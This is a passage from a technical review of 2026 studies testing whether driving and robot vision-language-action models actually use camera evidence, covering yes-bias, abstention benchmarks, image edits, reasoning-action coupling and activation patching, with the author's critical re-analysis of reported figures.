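The judge could be lenient. In one scene with water on the lens, GPT-4o listed vehicles, traffic signals and a wet road as the important objects but missed a cyclist. The answer still received 60 points, 25 of them for clarity and grammar. In another example, one answer scored 86 when the judge had only the reference answer and the marking scheme, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it also had both the question and a description of the object.

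Measures of word overlap can instead reward a model for learning a dataset's usual phrasing. A version of DriveLM's own model, fine-tuned on the dataset, led on such a measure, evidently for this reason, but the judge scored it below GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by extracting the key objects and the driving decision from a model's reasoning and requiring both to be correct.

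When a model guesses about a black image, its prior isn't overriding an observation, because no observation contradicts it. If the model has to choose an option, "going ahead" may be the best choice. The error is presenting that guess as a description of the scene. Some models could recognise a corrupted image but didn't take the corruption into account unless prompted. LLaVA-1.5, for example, identified the type of weather corruption in more than 60 percent of cases. When the question mentioned the corruption, several other models more often replied that they could not tell. But mentioning it also lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.7 points on images that were merely too bright, so the prompt may have made the model more cautious without making it better at judging what was still visible.

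### Yes-or-no questions about weather and junctions

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tests six open models on 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images. The images are 248 photographs from the driving dataset BDD100K, 72 versions of clear scenes with artificial weather added, and 200 front-camera images from nuScenes. Many questions concern a driver's decision, such as whether to turn on the headlights. Fixed rules derive the correct answers from the datasets' labels.

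The researchers measure bias with an affirmation gap, which is a model's accuracy when the correct answer is "yes" minus its accuracy when the correct answer is "no". A model that always answers "yes" has a gap of +100. For the questions about weather, the results were:

| Model | Correct (%) | Affirmation gap (points) | Answer changed with the weather (%) | Negated question correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
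| Moondream 2B | 60.1 | +29.5 | 13.4 | 36.6 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7 | −42.0 | 28.1 | 43.2 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7 | +2.0 | 39.3 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2 | −6.2 | 34.2 | 73.4 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8 | +18.4 | 27.9 | 52.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3 | −7.0 | 32.6 | 44.2 |

SmolVLM and PaliGemma have the same accuracy, but SmolVLM reaches it by answering "no" far too often. The bias also depends on the questions. At junctions, SmolVLM's gap shrank to −3.2 and InternVL3's to −2.5, while Moondream's grew to +39.5.

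Accuracy on the nuScenes questions is especially misleading. The scores for "yes" and "no" cases imply that the correct answer was "yes" for about a quarter of the questions. A program that always answered "no" would therefore score roughly 74 percent, and only Qwen2.5-VL, at 78.8 percent, did better.

All six models were more accurate at night than on clear days. Gangisetty and colleagues attribute this to questions about precautions, such as using headlights, whose answer is "yes" at night. This explanation fits Moondream's results, which were only 36.6 percent correct for clear scenes. It doesn't explain why SmolVLM, which favours "no", also did ten points better at night. There were only 17 night scenes, so the choice of photographs may have affected the results.

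In the no-image condition, the researchers replaced each picture with a blank one. They report that models still performed strongly and often gave confident driving advice when asked for reasons, though some refused to answer. Their evidence for this is mostly qualitative, and the yes-or-no format forces the models to guess.

Errors on negated questions are failures of language understanding, and a model could make them even if it encoded the road perfectly. The models usually gave the same answer to a reworded weather question, with consistency between 78.5 and 87.1 percent, but five of the six scored near or below 50 percent when the question included a negation. On negated questions, a model that ignored the word "not" would score about 100 minus its original accuracy. For Moondream that is 39.9 percent, close to its actual 36.6. For InternVL3 it is 24.2 percent, but the model scored 52.2,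 so the negation affected its answers some of the time.

### What a changed answer measures

For the weather comparison, Gangisetty and colleagues made foggy, rainy and snowy versions of 24 clear scenes and counted how often a model's answer differed between the clear and altered images. Across the six models, answers changed in 13.4 to 39.3 percent of comparisons, with a mean of 29.2 percent. The researchers interpret the low rates as limited visual grounding.

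But the measure counts answers that changed, not answers that should have changed. Fog may reverse the answer to "Should the driver slow down?" while leaving the answer to "Is there a traffic light ahead?" the same. Let r be the share of pairs in which the correct answer changes with the weather. Let h be how often the model changes its answer in those pairs, and f how often it changes its answer in the others. The reported share is then

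S = r · h + (1 − r) · f

If r is 30 percent, a perfect model (h = 1, f = 0) has an S of 30 percent. A model that changes 30 percent of its answers at random has the same S, and one that answers by coin toss has an S of 50 percent. The observed mean of 29.2 percent is therefore compatible with good grounding or with none. PaliGemma changed its answers most often but was less accurate overall than three models that changed theirs less often.

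For Moondream, other results support the researchers' interpretation. The model often answered "yes" about clear scenes when the correct answer was "no", which left little room for a change when the weather got worse. For the other models, the researchers would need to derive a correct answer for each altered image and report h and f separately. The rules that produced the original answers could probably produce many of the new ones, since many of these rules already use weather labels.

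The artificial weather adds further uncertainty. An image-degradation model produced the fog and rain, and the image generator Stable Diffusion produced the snow. The paper assumes that only the weather changed, but a generator can also alter small objects, and fog can hide a pedestrian. A model might therefore reasonably change its answer because different objects are visible, without reasoning about the weather. InternVL3's overall figure of 27.9 percent is also lower than its figures for fog, rain and snow, so it can't be an average of them.

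The models date from 2024 and 2025 and have at most about 8 billion parameters, and the researchers gave them no driving-specific training. Their results are weak evidence about current frontier models but are more relevant to driving VLAs, which often have backbones of this size.

### Answering only when the evidence is sufficient

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) gives models the option to abstain. Its benchmark, DriveAnswer, contains 20,151 questions about nuScenes scenes, each in two versions. The strong version includes the images needed to answer, and the weak version leaves out something essential. For example, the strong version may include several frames that show whether a car is moving, while the weak version has a single frame that shows the car but not its motion. The fact being asked about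 is the same in both versions, but the model should answer only in the strong one.

A human reviewer checked 120 of the pairs and agreed that the evidence was sufficient in 117 strong versions and insufficient in 117 weak ones. The main test used 2,830 questions from 38 scenes and five models without further training. In the strictest measure, the model also had to draw boxes around all the required visual evidence, with each box overlapping the reference by at least half of their combined area. The results, in percent, were:

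| Model | Correct with strong evidence | Abstained with weak evidence | Both on the same question | Both, with all evidence located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.31 | 69.47 | 44.35 | 21.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.81 | 49.26 | 17.42 | 7.49 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.44 | 44.06 | 13.71 | 0.04 |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.64 | 41.02 | 14.13 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.47 | 29.33 | 8.62 | 0.00 |

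Gemma's score drops from 67.31 to 21.55 percent because of separate failures. It loses about 23 points when it must also abstain correctly, and another 23 when it must locate the evidence. The near-zero scores for three models probably reflect trouble drawing boxes more than failure to use evidence. These models usually reported correctly whether an object was present, but almost none of their boxes matched, perhaps because they write coordinates differently. Models also give answers and boxes separately, so a correct box does not prove that the model used that region to answer.

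Whether a model abstained depended heavily on the type of question. Qwen3-VL-8B abstained in 92.2 percent of weak cases about spatial relations but in only 1.7 percent of those about motion, where it saw a single frame. With several frames, it was right about motion 83.2 percent of the time. Some single frames contain useful clues about motion, such as a car standing in a parking bay, but so few abstentions suggest that the model was not checking whether it had enough evidence.

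Removing the images completely had a different effect from DriveBench's black images. Gemma, which had the option to abstain, did so on 96.4 percent of the questions that were answerable with images. It abstained less often when the evidence was partial, answering 30.4 percent of the weak versions. Across most of the benchmark, all the relevant objects remain visible in about 60 percent of weak versions, so checking for their presence is not enough.

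Fine-tuning on matched pairs raised the rate of answering and abstaining correctly from 44.35 to 81.20 percent for Gemma and from 17.42 to 82.86 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B. This shows that models of this size can learn to abstain, but they may have learned a simpler rule. In the motion questions, the weak version keeps a single moment and the strong version has several, so a model could decide whether to answer by counting frames. The no-image test used only Gemma without fine-tuning, so it cannot rule this out.

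### Accuracy and confidence under degraded images

Lower confidence can still signal uncertainty in a model that always answers. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, examined whether confidence falls with image quality. They tested five models on four datasets, with glare, fog, motion blur and obstructions on the lens. Two of the models were built for driving: DriveFusionQA-4B and Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, a VLA that can also answer questions.

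The effect of corrupting the images depended on the dataset. On multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests, no corruption changed any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. On nuScenes questions about objects and their positions, glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1 to 29.5 percent and Alpamayo's from 50.0 to 45.1 percent. Most of the models were evidently using the images on nuScenes. The stable accuracy on the driving tests may mean that general driving knowledge was enough to answer many questions, or that the corrupted images were still clear enough.

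With glare, Qwen3.5-9B made many more mistakes on the nuScenes questions but was no less confident. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus this gap, which gives about 92 percent on clean images and 93 percent with glare.

The researchers also tested how well an uncertainty score that accounts for the image's contribution separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On the same questions, glare reduced this result from 67.0 to 60.0 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 64.7 to 52.1 for LLaVA-OneVision. For DriveFusionQA, it fell from 61.6 to 54.9 even though accuracy rose slightly, so the uncertainty score can become less reliable without a drop in accuracy.

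Mammen and colleagues then tried Visual Evidence Augmentation, which requires no retraining and uses a model's own attention to highlight relevant parts of the image before it answers. On clean images, Alpamayo gained 7.4 points on the driving theory questions and 8.0 on the nuScenes questions, but lost 4.1 on a dataset that requires reasoning about distance and motion. The researchers say this is because highlighting regions adds no information about change over time. LLaVA-OneVision lost 4.0 points on the nuScenes questions.

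Many of the gains persisted under corruption, but on the theory questions Alpamayo's confidence became less reliable even as its accuracy improved. The method usually takes less than a second per question, but it takes about three seconds for DriveFusionQA on the distance and motion dataset, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel about 40 metres.

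## Editing road scenes and stated reasons in driving models

A model's answers about a scene don't show which inputs it uses to plan, so some researchers edit the inputs and measure how the planned path changes. They paste a vehicle into a camera image or erase one, while keeping the car's speed, motion history and route command fixed. Many driving VLAs write out reasons before they plan, and researchers can rewrite those reasons to test whether the path depends on them.

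### A vehicle pasted ahead of the car

Park and Shim pasted a cut-out of a vehicle, called a sprite, into front-camera images from the nuScenes validation set so that it appeared close ahead. They compared the endpoint of the model's three-second path before and after the edit. A negative change means a shorter path, as expected if the model brakes.

| Model | Parameters | Average change in endpoint (m) | Samples in which the car slowed (%) |
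|---|---|---|---|
| Impromptu-VLA | 3 billion | 0.00 | 38.8 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 10 billion | −0.12 | 54.5 |
| OpenDriveVLA | 0.5 billion | −0.06 | 44.2 |
| Park and Shim's own model | 0.5 billion | −1.04 | 63.8 |

On average, the three existing models barely changed their plans. An ego-state prior would produce this result, because the speed, history and command still came from the original drive. If the edit had only changed the paths at random, about half would have become shorter, which is close to Alpamayo-R1's 54.5 percent.

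However, large changes in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero. The endpoint of Park and Shim's own model moved by 2.51 metres on average if direction is ignored. The signed average was −1.04 metres, so shorter paths contributed 1.78 metres to the unsigned average and longer ones 0.74 metres. So in some frames, the model planned to drive farther after a vehicle appeared in front of it.

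Even a shortening of 1.04 metres is a weak response to a vehicle directly ahead. In the two groups of frames for which Park and Shim report speeds, the cars averaged about 6 metres per second, or 18 metres in three seconds, so the average shortening was about 6 percent of the distance. Some cars were probably already stationary and could not slow down further, which lowers the average. Still, the test shows only that this model reacts more than the others, and gives little evidence about whether it would avoid a collision.

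To check whether the model was reacting to an obstacle or just to an added patch of pixels, Park and Shim varied the sprite's size and position. They averaged 50 sampled paths per frame and used the same random noise before and after the edit.

| Position of the sprite | Relative size | Average change (m) | Average change ignoring direction (m) | Frames with a change under 1 m (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
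| On the road, near | 1.8 | −1.04 | 2.51 | 27.8 |
| On the road, far | 0.5 | −0.54 | 1.81 | 44.0 |
| At the horizon | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.74 | 77.0 |
| In the sky, small | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 77.6 |
| In the sky, larger | 0.5 | +0.10 | 1.04 | 63.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the two sprites of size 0.5. The one on the road had the larger effect in 65.5 percent of frames, and on average it left the path 0.64 metres shorter than the one in the sky. Position clearly affects this model's planned path. But the car in the sky, which is no reason to change a plan, still moved the endpoint by a metre or more in 36.8 percent of frames, so part of the response is to the pasted patch itself. Park and Shim ran this control only on their own model.

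### Whether a pasted image is a fair test

A sprite may have the wrong lighting, cast no shadow or seem to float above the road. In *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark of edited traffic scenes, the best image editor successfully removed vehicles in 90.0 percent of cases but successfully inserted them in only 76.7 percent. Insertion is harder because a new vehicle must match the lane, direction, scale and light and touch the ground in the right place.

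Timing is another problem because Alpamayo-R1 normally receives several frames from each of four cameras. If a vehicle appears only in the latest front image, it conflicts with the other images, and a model could reasonably give it little weight. nuScenes data is also not in the Alpamayo models' native input format.

A missing reaction may also be a perception failure, if the model never encoded the sprite as a vehicle.

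These objections weaken the test but don't make it worthless. Park and Shim's model reacted more strongly to a sprite on the road than to the same sprite in the sky, so the images contained usable evidence of an obstacle. A careful driver would also slow down for something that looked like a badly lit cardboard car.

Human checks can at least rule out poor edits. For *SparseWAM* (2026), two annotators inspected 1,600 pairs of images in which an editor had removed the lead vehicle, added a pedestrian, or changed the scene to night or rain. They checked that the edit was complete, that the road, viewpoint and other road users were unchanged, and that the result looked like a photograph.

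A planner that uses only one image avoids the problem of contradictory views. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built one without a language model and edited objects in the road scene, such as traffic lights and stop signs, while holding past motion and route fixed. Some of the planner's internal features responded consistently to these edits. They also combined 9,000 images with three route commands and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3 percent of the variation in the internal features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5 percent. The remaining variation, roughly two thirds, came from the command and history. These shares depend on which commands and histories the researchers chose, but the results show that a planner can respond to specific objects even when most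 of its internal variation comes from other inputs.

### Erasing objects one at a time

Erasing an object avoids most of the problems of inserting one, but the result is harder to interpret. A car should react to a vehicle just ahead in almost every scene, but it often has no reason to behave differently when one object is removed. For example, a car waiting behind two others at a red light should keep waiting if one of them is erased.

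In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) built Counter-nuScenes, a set of 3,062 image pairs from 210 scenes. For each scene, they chose the front-camera frame with the most detected objects, outlined every object with a segmentation model, and used Google's Gemini image tools to erase one object at a time and fill the gap with plausible background. They gave the images to Alpamayo 1, from the same family as Alpamayo-R1, and compared the average of its sampled paths before and after each edit. The model received a single still image, with the input from all other cameras set to zero, so no other view could contradict the edit, but the model also had far less information than usual.

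Erasing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a truck by 0.51, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. These distances cannot be negative, so random differences between runs inflate all of them. This noise seems considerable, since only 39.7 percent of the objects ranked among a scene's three most influential stayed in the top three across runs with three random seeds. Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object, but unstable sampling would give the same result.

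Larger objects also had larger effects. The top-ranked object in a scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second-ranked 13,932. Large vehicles may really matter more, or the model may respond to the size of the repainted area. Repainting an empty stretch of road of the same size would help separate these explanations.

The results for traffic lights are better evidence of visual grounding, because the lights are small. The researchers could identify the colour of 119 of the 531 lights. Erasing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres, and erasing a green one moved it by 0.23 metres. A model that uses the signal would be expected to behave this way, but Panda and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that the path of a car waiting at a red light is so predictable that any disturbance produces a larger shift.

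Erasing an object moved the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3 percent of cases. Panda and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model considers the whole scene instead of tracking the most safety-critical object. But random shifts would also improve the match about half the time. Human drivers reacted to the real objects, so erasing an important one should usually make the match worse. The scenes contained about 14 objects each, and most of them probably had no consistent influence.

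Some rankings were odd. In one scene, a tennis racket had the largest effect, and in another, a pedestrian who had finished crossing ranked above one stepping into the car's path. The rankings changed so much between seeds that single cases like these are weak evidence.

The researchers also examined the internal state that passes from the VLM to the network that draws the path. In 16.9 percent of cases, an edit changed this state by more than the median amount but changed the path's accuracy by less than the median. If the two changes were unrelated, 25 percent of cases would fall in this group, so the lower figure means that larger internal changes tended to occur with larger changes in accuracy, though the link was loose. The figure doesn't measure how often the model ignores objects it has encoded.

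### Erasing the object a model gives as its reason

If a driving model names an object as the reason for its action, that object should affect what the model does. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by erasing the named object, then having the model write new reasons and plan a new path. They used Alpamayo-1.5, Alpamayo-R1 and AutoVLA, a VLA that writes its reasoning and then outputs movements as tokens. The scenes came from PhysicalAI-AV, an Nvidia dataset of real drives.

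Manalu and colleagues edited their images more carefully than the other studies that erased or pasted objects. They located the named object in every camera view and frame where it was visible, and corrected the outlines by hand. Five annotators then rated three removal methods on realism, completeness, leftover effects and preservation of the rest of the scene. The best method, ObjectClear, averaged 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, partly because it also removes shadows and reflections. The researchers excluded edits that left a clue, such as the red glow of an erased vehicle's tail lights. The final sets contained 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

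After the edit, the models' new reasons no longer mentioned the erased object as present or relevant, so to that extent the text tracked the image. However, the path did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote "nudge right", giving a stopped truck on the left as the reason. With the truck erased, it wrote "nudge left" and gave a vehicle entering from the right as the reason, but its path stayed almost the same.

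These mismatches come from manual inspection, and Manalu and colleagues give no rate for them. A model can also fairly easily stop mentioning something that is no longer visible. An unchanged path is an error only if the erased object was the sole reason for the manoeuvre. In the truck example, the contradiction between the new reason and the path is the stronger evidence.

### Rewriting a model's reasons

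In their other main experiment, Manalu and colleagues kept the images unchanged, had each model write its reasons, and made it plan from an edited version of that text. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed the decision it stated. To change the decision, they had a language model rewrite it, negated it with a fixed template, or substituted a decision from another scene.

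Any change of wording can disturb a network a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also had a language model paraphrase the original reasons, and they subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

effect of an edit = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

Here D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. This experiment included a fourth model, ORION, whose planner depends on a special planning token instead of directly on the written text. The effects in metres were:

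| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
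| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 did the opposite, and all three changes of decision moved its path. The largest effect of changed meaning in any model was 19.46 percent of the blanking response, for Alpamayo-1.5 with a rewritten decision. (Deleting AutoVLA's text had a larger effect on PhysicalAI-AV, about 26 percent.)

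Manalu and colleagues conclude that the models' reasons are only weakly coupled to their driving. This seems right for AutoVLA and ORION, but the percentage may understate the coupling for Alpamayo-1.5. Blanking the cameras removes the lanes, curves and other road users all at once and gives the model an unfamiliar input, so its path can change by many metres. Changing "nudge right" to "nudge left" should move the car by only a metre or two. Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's endpoint 2.09 metres farther than paraphrasing it did, which is enough to matter on a road.

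These distances also do not show whether the path changed in the direction of the edited decision. Sometimes the path should not follow the edit. If the edit changes the decision to "proceed" while the image shows a pedestrian in front of the car, the path should follow the image. A weak effect is a problem for anyone who treats the text as an explanation, but it doesn't by itself show that a prior is overriding the camera.

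Each comparison stays within one trained model, so the experiment tests whether that model's path depends on its text. DriveMind could not test this because it compared separately trained agents.

### Stated directions on curved roads

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons agree with the paths that follow them. They selected the scenes in which a model's text committed it to going left or right, then used the sideways position of the path's endpoint to determine which way the model planned to go.

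| Model and dataset | Path agreed with the stated direction | Agreement (%) | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8 | 0.01 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8 | 0.27 |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6 | 7.06 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2 | not given |

The agreement for both Alpamayo models is about what a coin toss would produce. But road curvature could explain some of this, because a car that nudges right within its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up to the left of where it started. Over a distance d on a curve of radius R, the road moves sideways by about

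d² / (2R)

Alpamayo-R1 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, which is 96 metres at 15 metres per second. On a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the road's curve shifts the endpoint sideways by about 4.6 metres, several times as much as a nudge around a parked truck. In that case, the endpoint mostly reflects which way the road bends.

The tiny median distance doesn't fully rule this out. If curves scatter the endpoints with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the 155 scenes divide about equally between left and right, the two medians would typically differ by about a metre by chance. That is enough to hide the effect of small nudges.

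AutoVLA's high agreement may have a different cause. A gap of 7 metres suggests that many of its cases were real turns at junctions. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, so its text and its path could both follow "turn left" without the path depending on the text, which would fit its weak response to rewritten decisions. The difference between models may therefore largely reflect the difference between turns and nudges.

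Measuring the endpoint from the centre of the lane would remove most of the curvature, as would comparing two paths from the same scene before and after a change of stated direction. The text-editing experiment made such comparisons, but it combined changes of direction with changes of speed. Alpamayo-1.5's text may affect its speed but have little effect on how far it moves sideways, which would make the two results compatible.

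### Contradictory reasons in one scene

*CausalDriveBench* reports a more extreme result for Alpamayo-1.5. In a scene where the car accelerates through a green light, the researchers replaced the model's reasons with five incompatible ones: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, speed up, turn left, and turn right. They repeated this with the images masked, the motion history masked, and both masked.

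The stated reasons did not affect Alpamayo-1.5's path in any of these conditions. They had no effect on the path of OpenREAD, another driving VLA, when it had the images, but they had some effect when the researchers masked the images and a stronger one when they masked the motion history too. Two general VLMs, Qwen3-VL-8B and Cosmos-Reason2, produced paths that did not depend on the reasons when they had images, and meaningless paths when they did not.

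*CausalDriveBench* concludes that reasoning in driving VLAs is ornamental, but this experiment covers one scene, and the researchers judged the paths by eye. Manalu and colleagues found a measurable effect in the same model across 349 recorded events with three random seeds. The scene may have been unusual. The inserted text may also never have reached the part of Alpamayo-1.5 that draws the path, which would explain why "turn left" had no effect even when the model had neither images nor motion history. OpenREAD's result is easier to interpret because its path responded to the text once the stronger evidence was gone.

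The same benchmark includes 1,000 cases in which the prompt describes a change to the scene, such as a red light instead of a green one, but the images stay the same. A reference path shows how the car should respond to the change. ORION's path remained essentially unchanged in 98.7 percent of cases, compared with 89.0 percent for another VLA, RecogDrive, and 34.0 percent for Alpamayo-1.5. The most responsive model, WiseAD, changed its path in the right direction in 48.7 percent of cases. These are failures to act on an imagined situation, but they are ambiguous as tests of visual grounding, because a model that keeps driving when the images show a green light is acting consistently with the images.

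### Explanations and paths under fog, noise and darkness

Degraded images affect the explanation and the path at the same time. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenarios and repeated each one under eight degradations: four levels of noise, two levels of fog, darkness and excessive brightness. They compared the resulting explanations and paths with those from the clean images.

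The explanation changed in 5,443 of 15,968 comparisons. The path shifted by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed exactly the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a stable explanation is a good sign that the path is stable.

These distances can't be shifts at a typical point on the path. They average about 10 metres over all the comparisons, but the model's average error against the human driver's path rose only from 2.00 metres on clean images to between 2.01 and 2.30 on degraded ones. Shifts of 10 metres at a typical point would have raised it far more. The figures make sense as a single distance calculated over all 64 points together, which is eight times the root-mean-square shift per point. On that reading, the path shifted by about 2.7 metres per point when the explanation changed and 0.5 metres when it did not. The ratio is still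 about five to one, but the shifts are much smaller. A deviation of 5 metres would then be only about 0.6 metres per point, so the paper's claim that it is enough to cross several lanes wouldn't hold.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. A degraded image could alter the text and the path separately. The sampling procedure may also have contributed. They reset the random seed before each run, but if the model draws random numbers for the text before those for the path, a longer or shorter explanation would change the random numbers used for the path. Some of the gap could then arise even if the meaning of the text had no effect on the path.

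They also tested the model with almost no explanation by limiting its text to a single token. Averaged across conditions, the path error was 2.33 metres without the explanation and 2.06 metres with it, a reduction of 11.8 percent. The model evidently benefits from writing something first, but it is less clear whether the content helps, because the extra tokens also give the network more computation. Manalu and colleagues found that deleting Alpamayo-R1's text changed its path, while replacing the text with filler of the same length hardly changed it.

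Darkness changed 39.0 percent of the explanations but raised the average error by only about 0.05 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the text responded to the darkness while the motion history kept the path from changing. However, 51.7 percent of the paths in darkness exceeded their 5-metre threshold for a large shift, a slightly larger share than under moderate noise. These shifts did not consistently move the paths away from the human driver's, so the average error can hide a response to the image, as a signed average can in the obstacle test.

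Under heavy noise, the model's explanation became a poor predictor of its path. Even when the explanation stayed the same, the path shifted by 8.6 metres on the paper's measure, or roughly a metre per point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that the text was then based mainly on language priors. In one failure, "keep distance to the lead vehicle" changed to "keep lane", and the explanation stated that no other road user needed attention. The model's text expressed no more doubt about corrupted images than about clean ones.

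### A strong response to blank cameras and a weak one to a single car

Blanking the cameras moves Alpamayo-R1's path by 3.24 metres on average, but pasting a vehicle in front of the car changes the path's endpoint by only −0.12 metres. Differences between the two tests explain some of this gap. The first figure ignores direction, while opposite changes cancel out in the second. The tests also use different datasets, and the path in the obstacle test covers three seconds instead of 6.4.

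The rest is plausible if the model uses its cameras mainly to follow the road, since few training frames reward a reaction to a particular obstacle. Such a model could rely heavily on its images but give too little weight to the one object that should change the plan. On clean images, Alpamayo-R1's average error was 2.00 metres, compared with 6.32 metres for a path that continued straight ahead at constant speed. The model is therefore not blind and does much more than extrapolate, but an ego-state prior could still override the evidence of a stopped vehicle.

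The mismatch between text and path has a similar explanation. In the Alpamayo models, a VLM writes the reasons and a separate action expert draws the path using the VLM's internal state. Both can use the image, but training pushes the text towards a plausible description and the path towards the recorded movement. A model can therefore stop mentioning an erased truck and still plan the same manoeuvre. A false motion history also reversed the path of DriveMind's agent but not its reasoning.

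Neither test alone establishes an override. Erasing the truck changed what the model wrote, so the model had encoded the change, but the scene may not have required a different path. The pasted vehicle did require a different path, but there is less evidence that the models encoded it.

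## Interventions inside the network of a robot policy

Researchers can tell an override from a perception failure in a robot policy by changing the computation inside the trained network while keeping the camera images and the instruction the same.

### Two routes from instruction to action

Each layer of a transformer updates every token with information from other tokens, and attention determines how much token i takes from token j:

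w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

The layer computes a query q_i from token i and a key k_j from token j, both vectors of dimension d. For each token i, the weights w_ij add up to 1 over all j. When w_ij is large, token i attends strongly to token j. A mask sets chosen weights w_ij to zero, so that no information passes directly from token j to token i.

In the VLA π0.5, image and instruction tokens attend to each other, and action tokens attend to both. The word "butter" in an instruction can therefore affect the robot's movement in two ways. In what Zhang, Li and colleagues call the grounding pathway, image tokens attend to the word, which marks where the butter now is in the image, and action tokens then attend to those image tokens. In the direct pathway, action tokens attend to the instruction itself.

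In some VLAs, image tokens cannot attend to the instruction because it comes later in the sequence. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) examines two such models, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. Their text tokens have to combine the instruction with the image before the action expert can use the result.

### Encoding a fact and acting on it

Suppose one layer's state contains an object's usual position u and its current position c, and the rest of the network computes the movement from u alone. A probe can recover c perfectly from this state, yet changing c would never change the movement. Attention weights have a similar limitation, because a token may attend strongly to part of an image and later layers may then discard that information.

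Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out what it uses. Zhou and colleagues did this with activation patching, copying internal states between two runs of a VLM. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that the method's main drawback is that every layer and position requires a full extra run.

*Causal Analysis* measures the effect of a patch on the arm's path τ as

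E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖²

Here τ_o is the original path, τ_patch is the path after the patch, and τ_ref is the path the arm takes when someone requests the other object in the same scene. A value of 0 means the patch did not move the path towards the reference, and 1 means the patch moved the path all the way.

The effects were concentrated in a few layers. Patching what MolmoBot's action expert receives from layer 24 of 36 moved the path more than halfway. In π0.5, patching three neighbouring layers moved it more than 70 percent of the way. Inside the VLM, earlier states of the object's noun determined which object the arm went for, while later states of other text tokens determined where it went. In π0.5, the image tokens also carried this location.

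The researchers then restricted π0.5's action expert to layers 14 to 16 of the VLM's 18. On a real robot, the restricted policy succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the original. The expert evidently did not need direct access to the other layers, even if a probe could decode information from them.

### Blocking each route in π0.5

Zhang, Li and colleagues first measured attention from an object's name to the image, using nine objects in new positions. In π0.5, the name's attention to the moved object was 6.38 times the image average, compared with 1.30 times at the same spot when the instruction named something else. In one example, moving a wine bottle raised the share of attention on its new position from 0 to 30 percent. Attention from the name therefore follows the object to its current position, but this alone does not show that the position affects the arm.

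For that, the researchers masked each route separately in the trials where the requested object had swapped places with another. They again recorded where the gripper first closed, and did not count reaches in the two tasks where the moved object stood on a spot familiar from other tasks. The results for 200 trials per row were:

| Policy and blocked route | Closed on the moved object | Closed at its old place | Completed the task |
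|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, none | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| π0.5, through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| π0.5, direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| π0.5, both | 4 | 86 | 8 |
| π0, none | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0, through the image | 0 | 126 | 22 |
| π0, direct | 0 | 198 | 0 |
| π0, both | 2 | 128 | 19 |

The number of completions can exceed the number of reaches because completions include all five tasks. Blocking the direct route raised π0.5's total reaches across all five tasks from 43 to 104.

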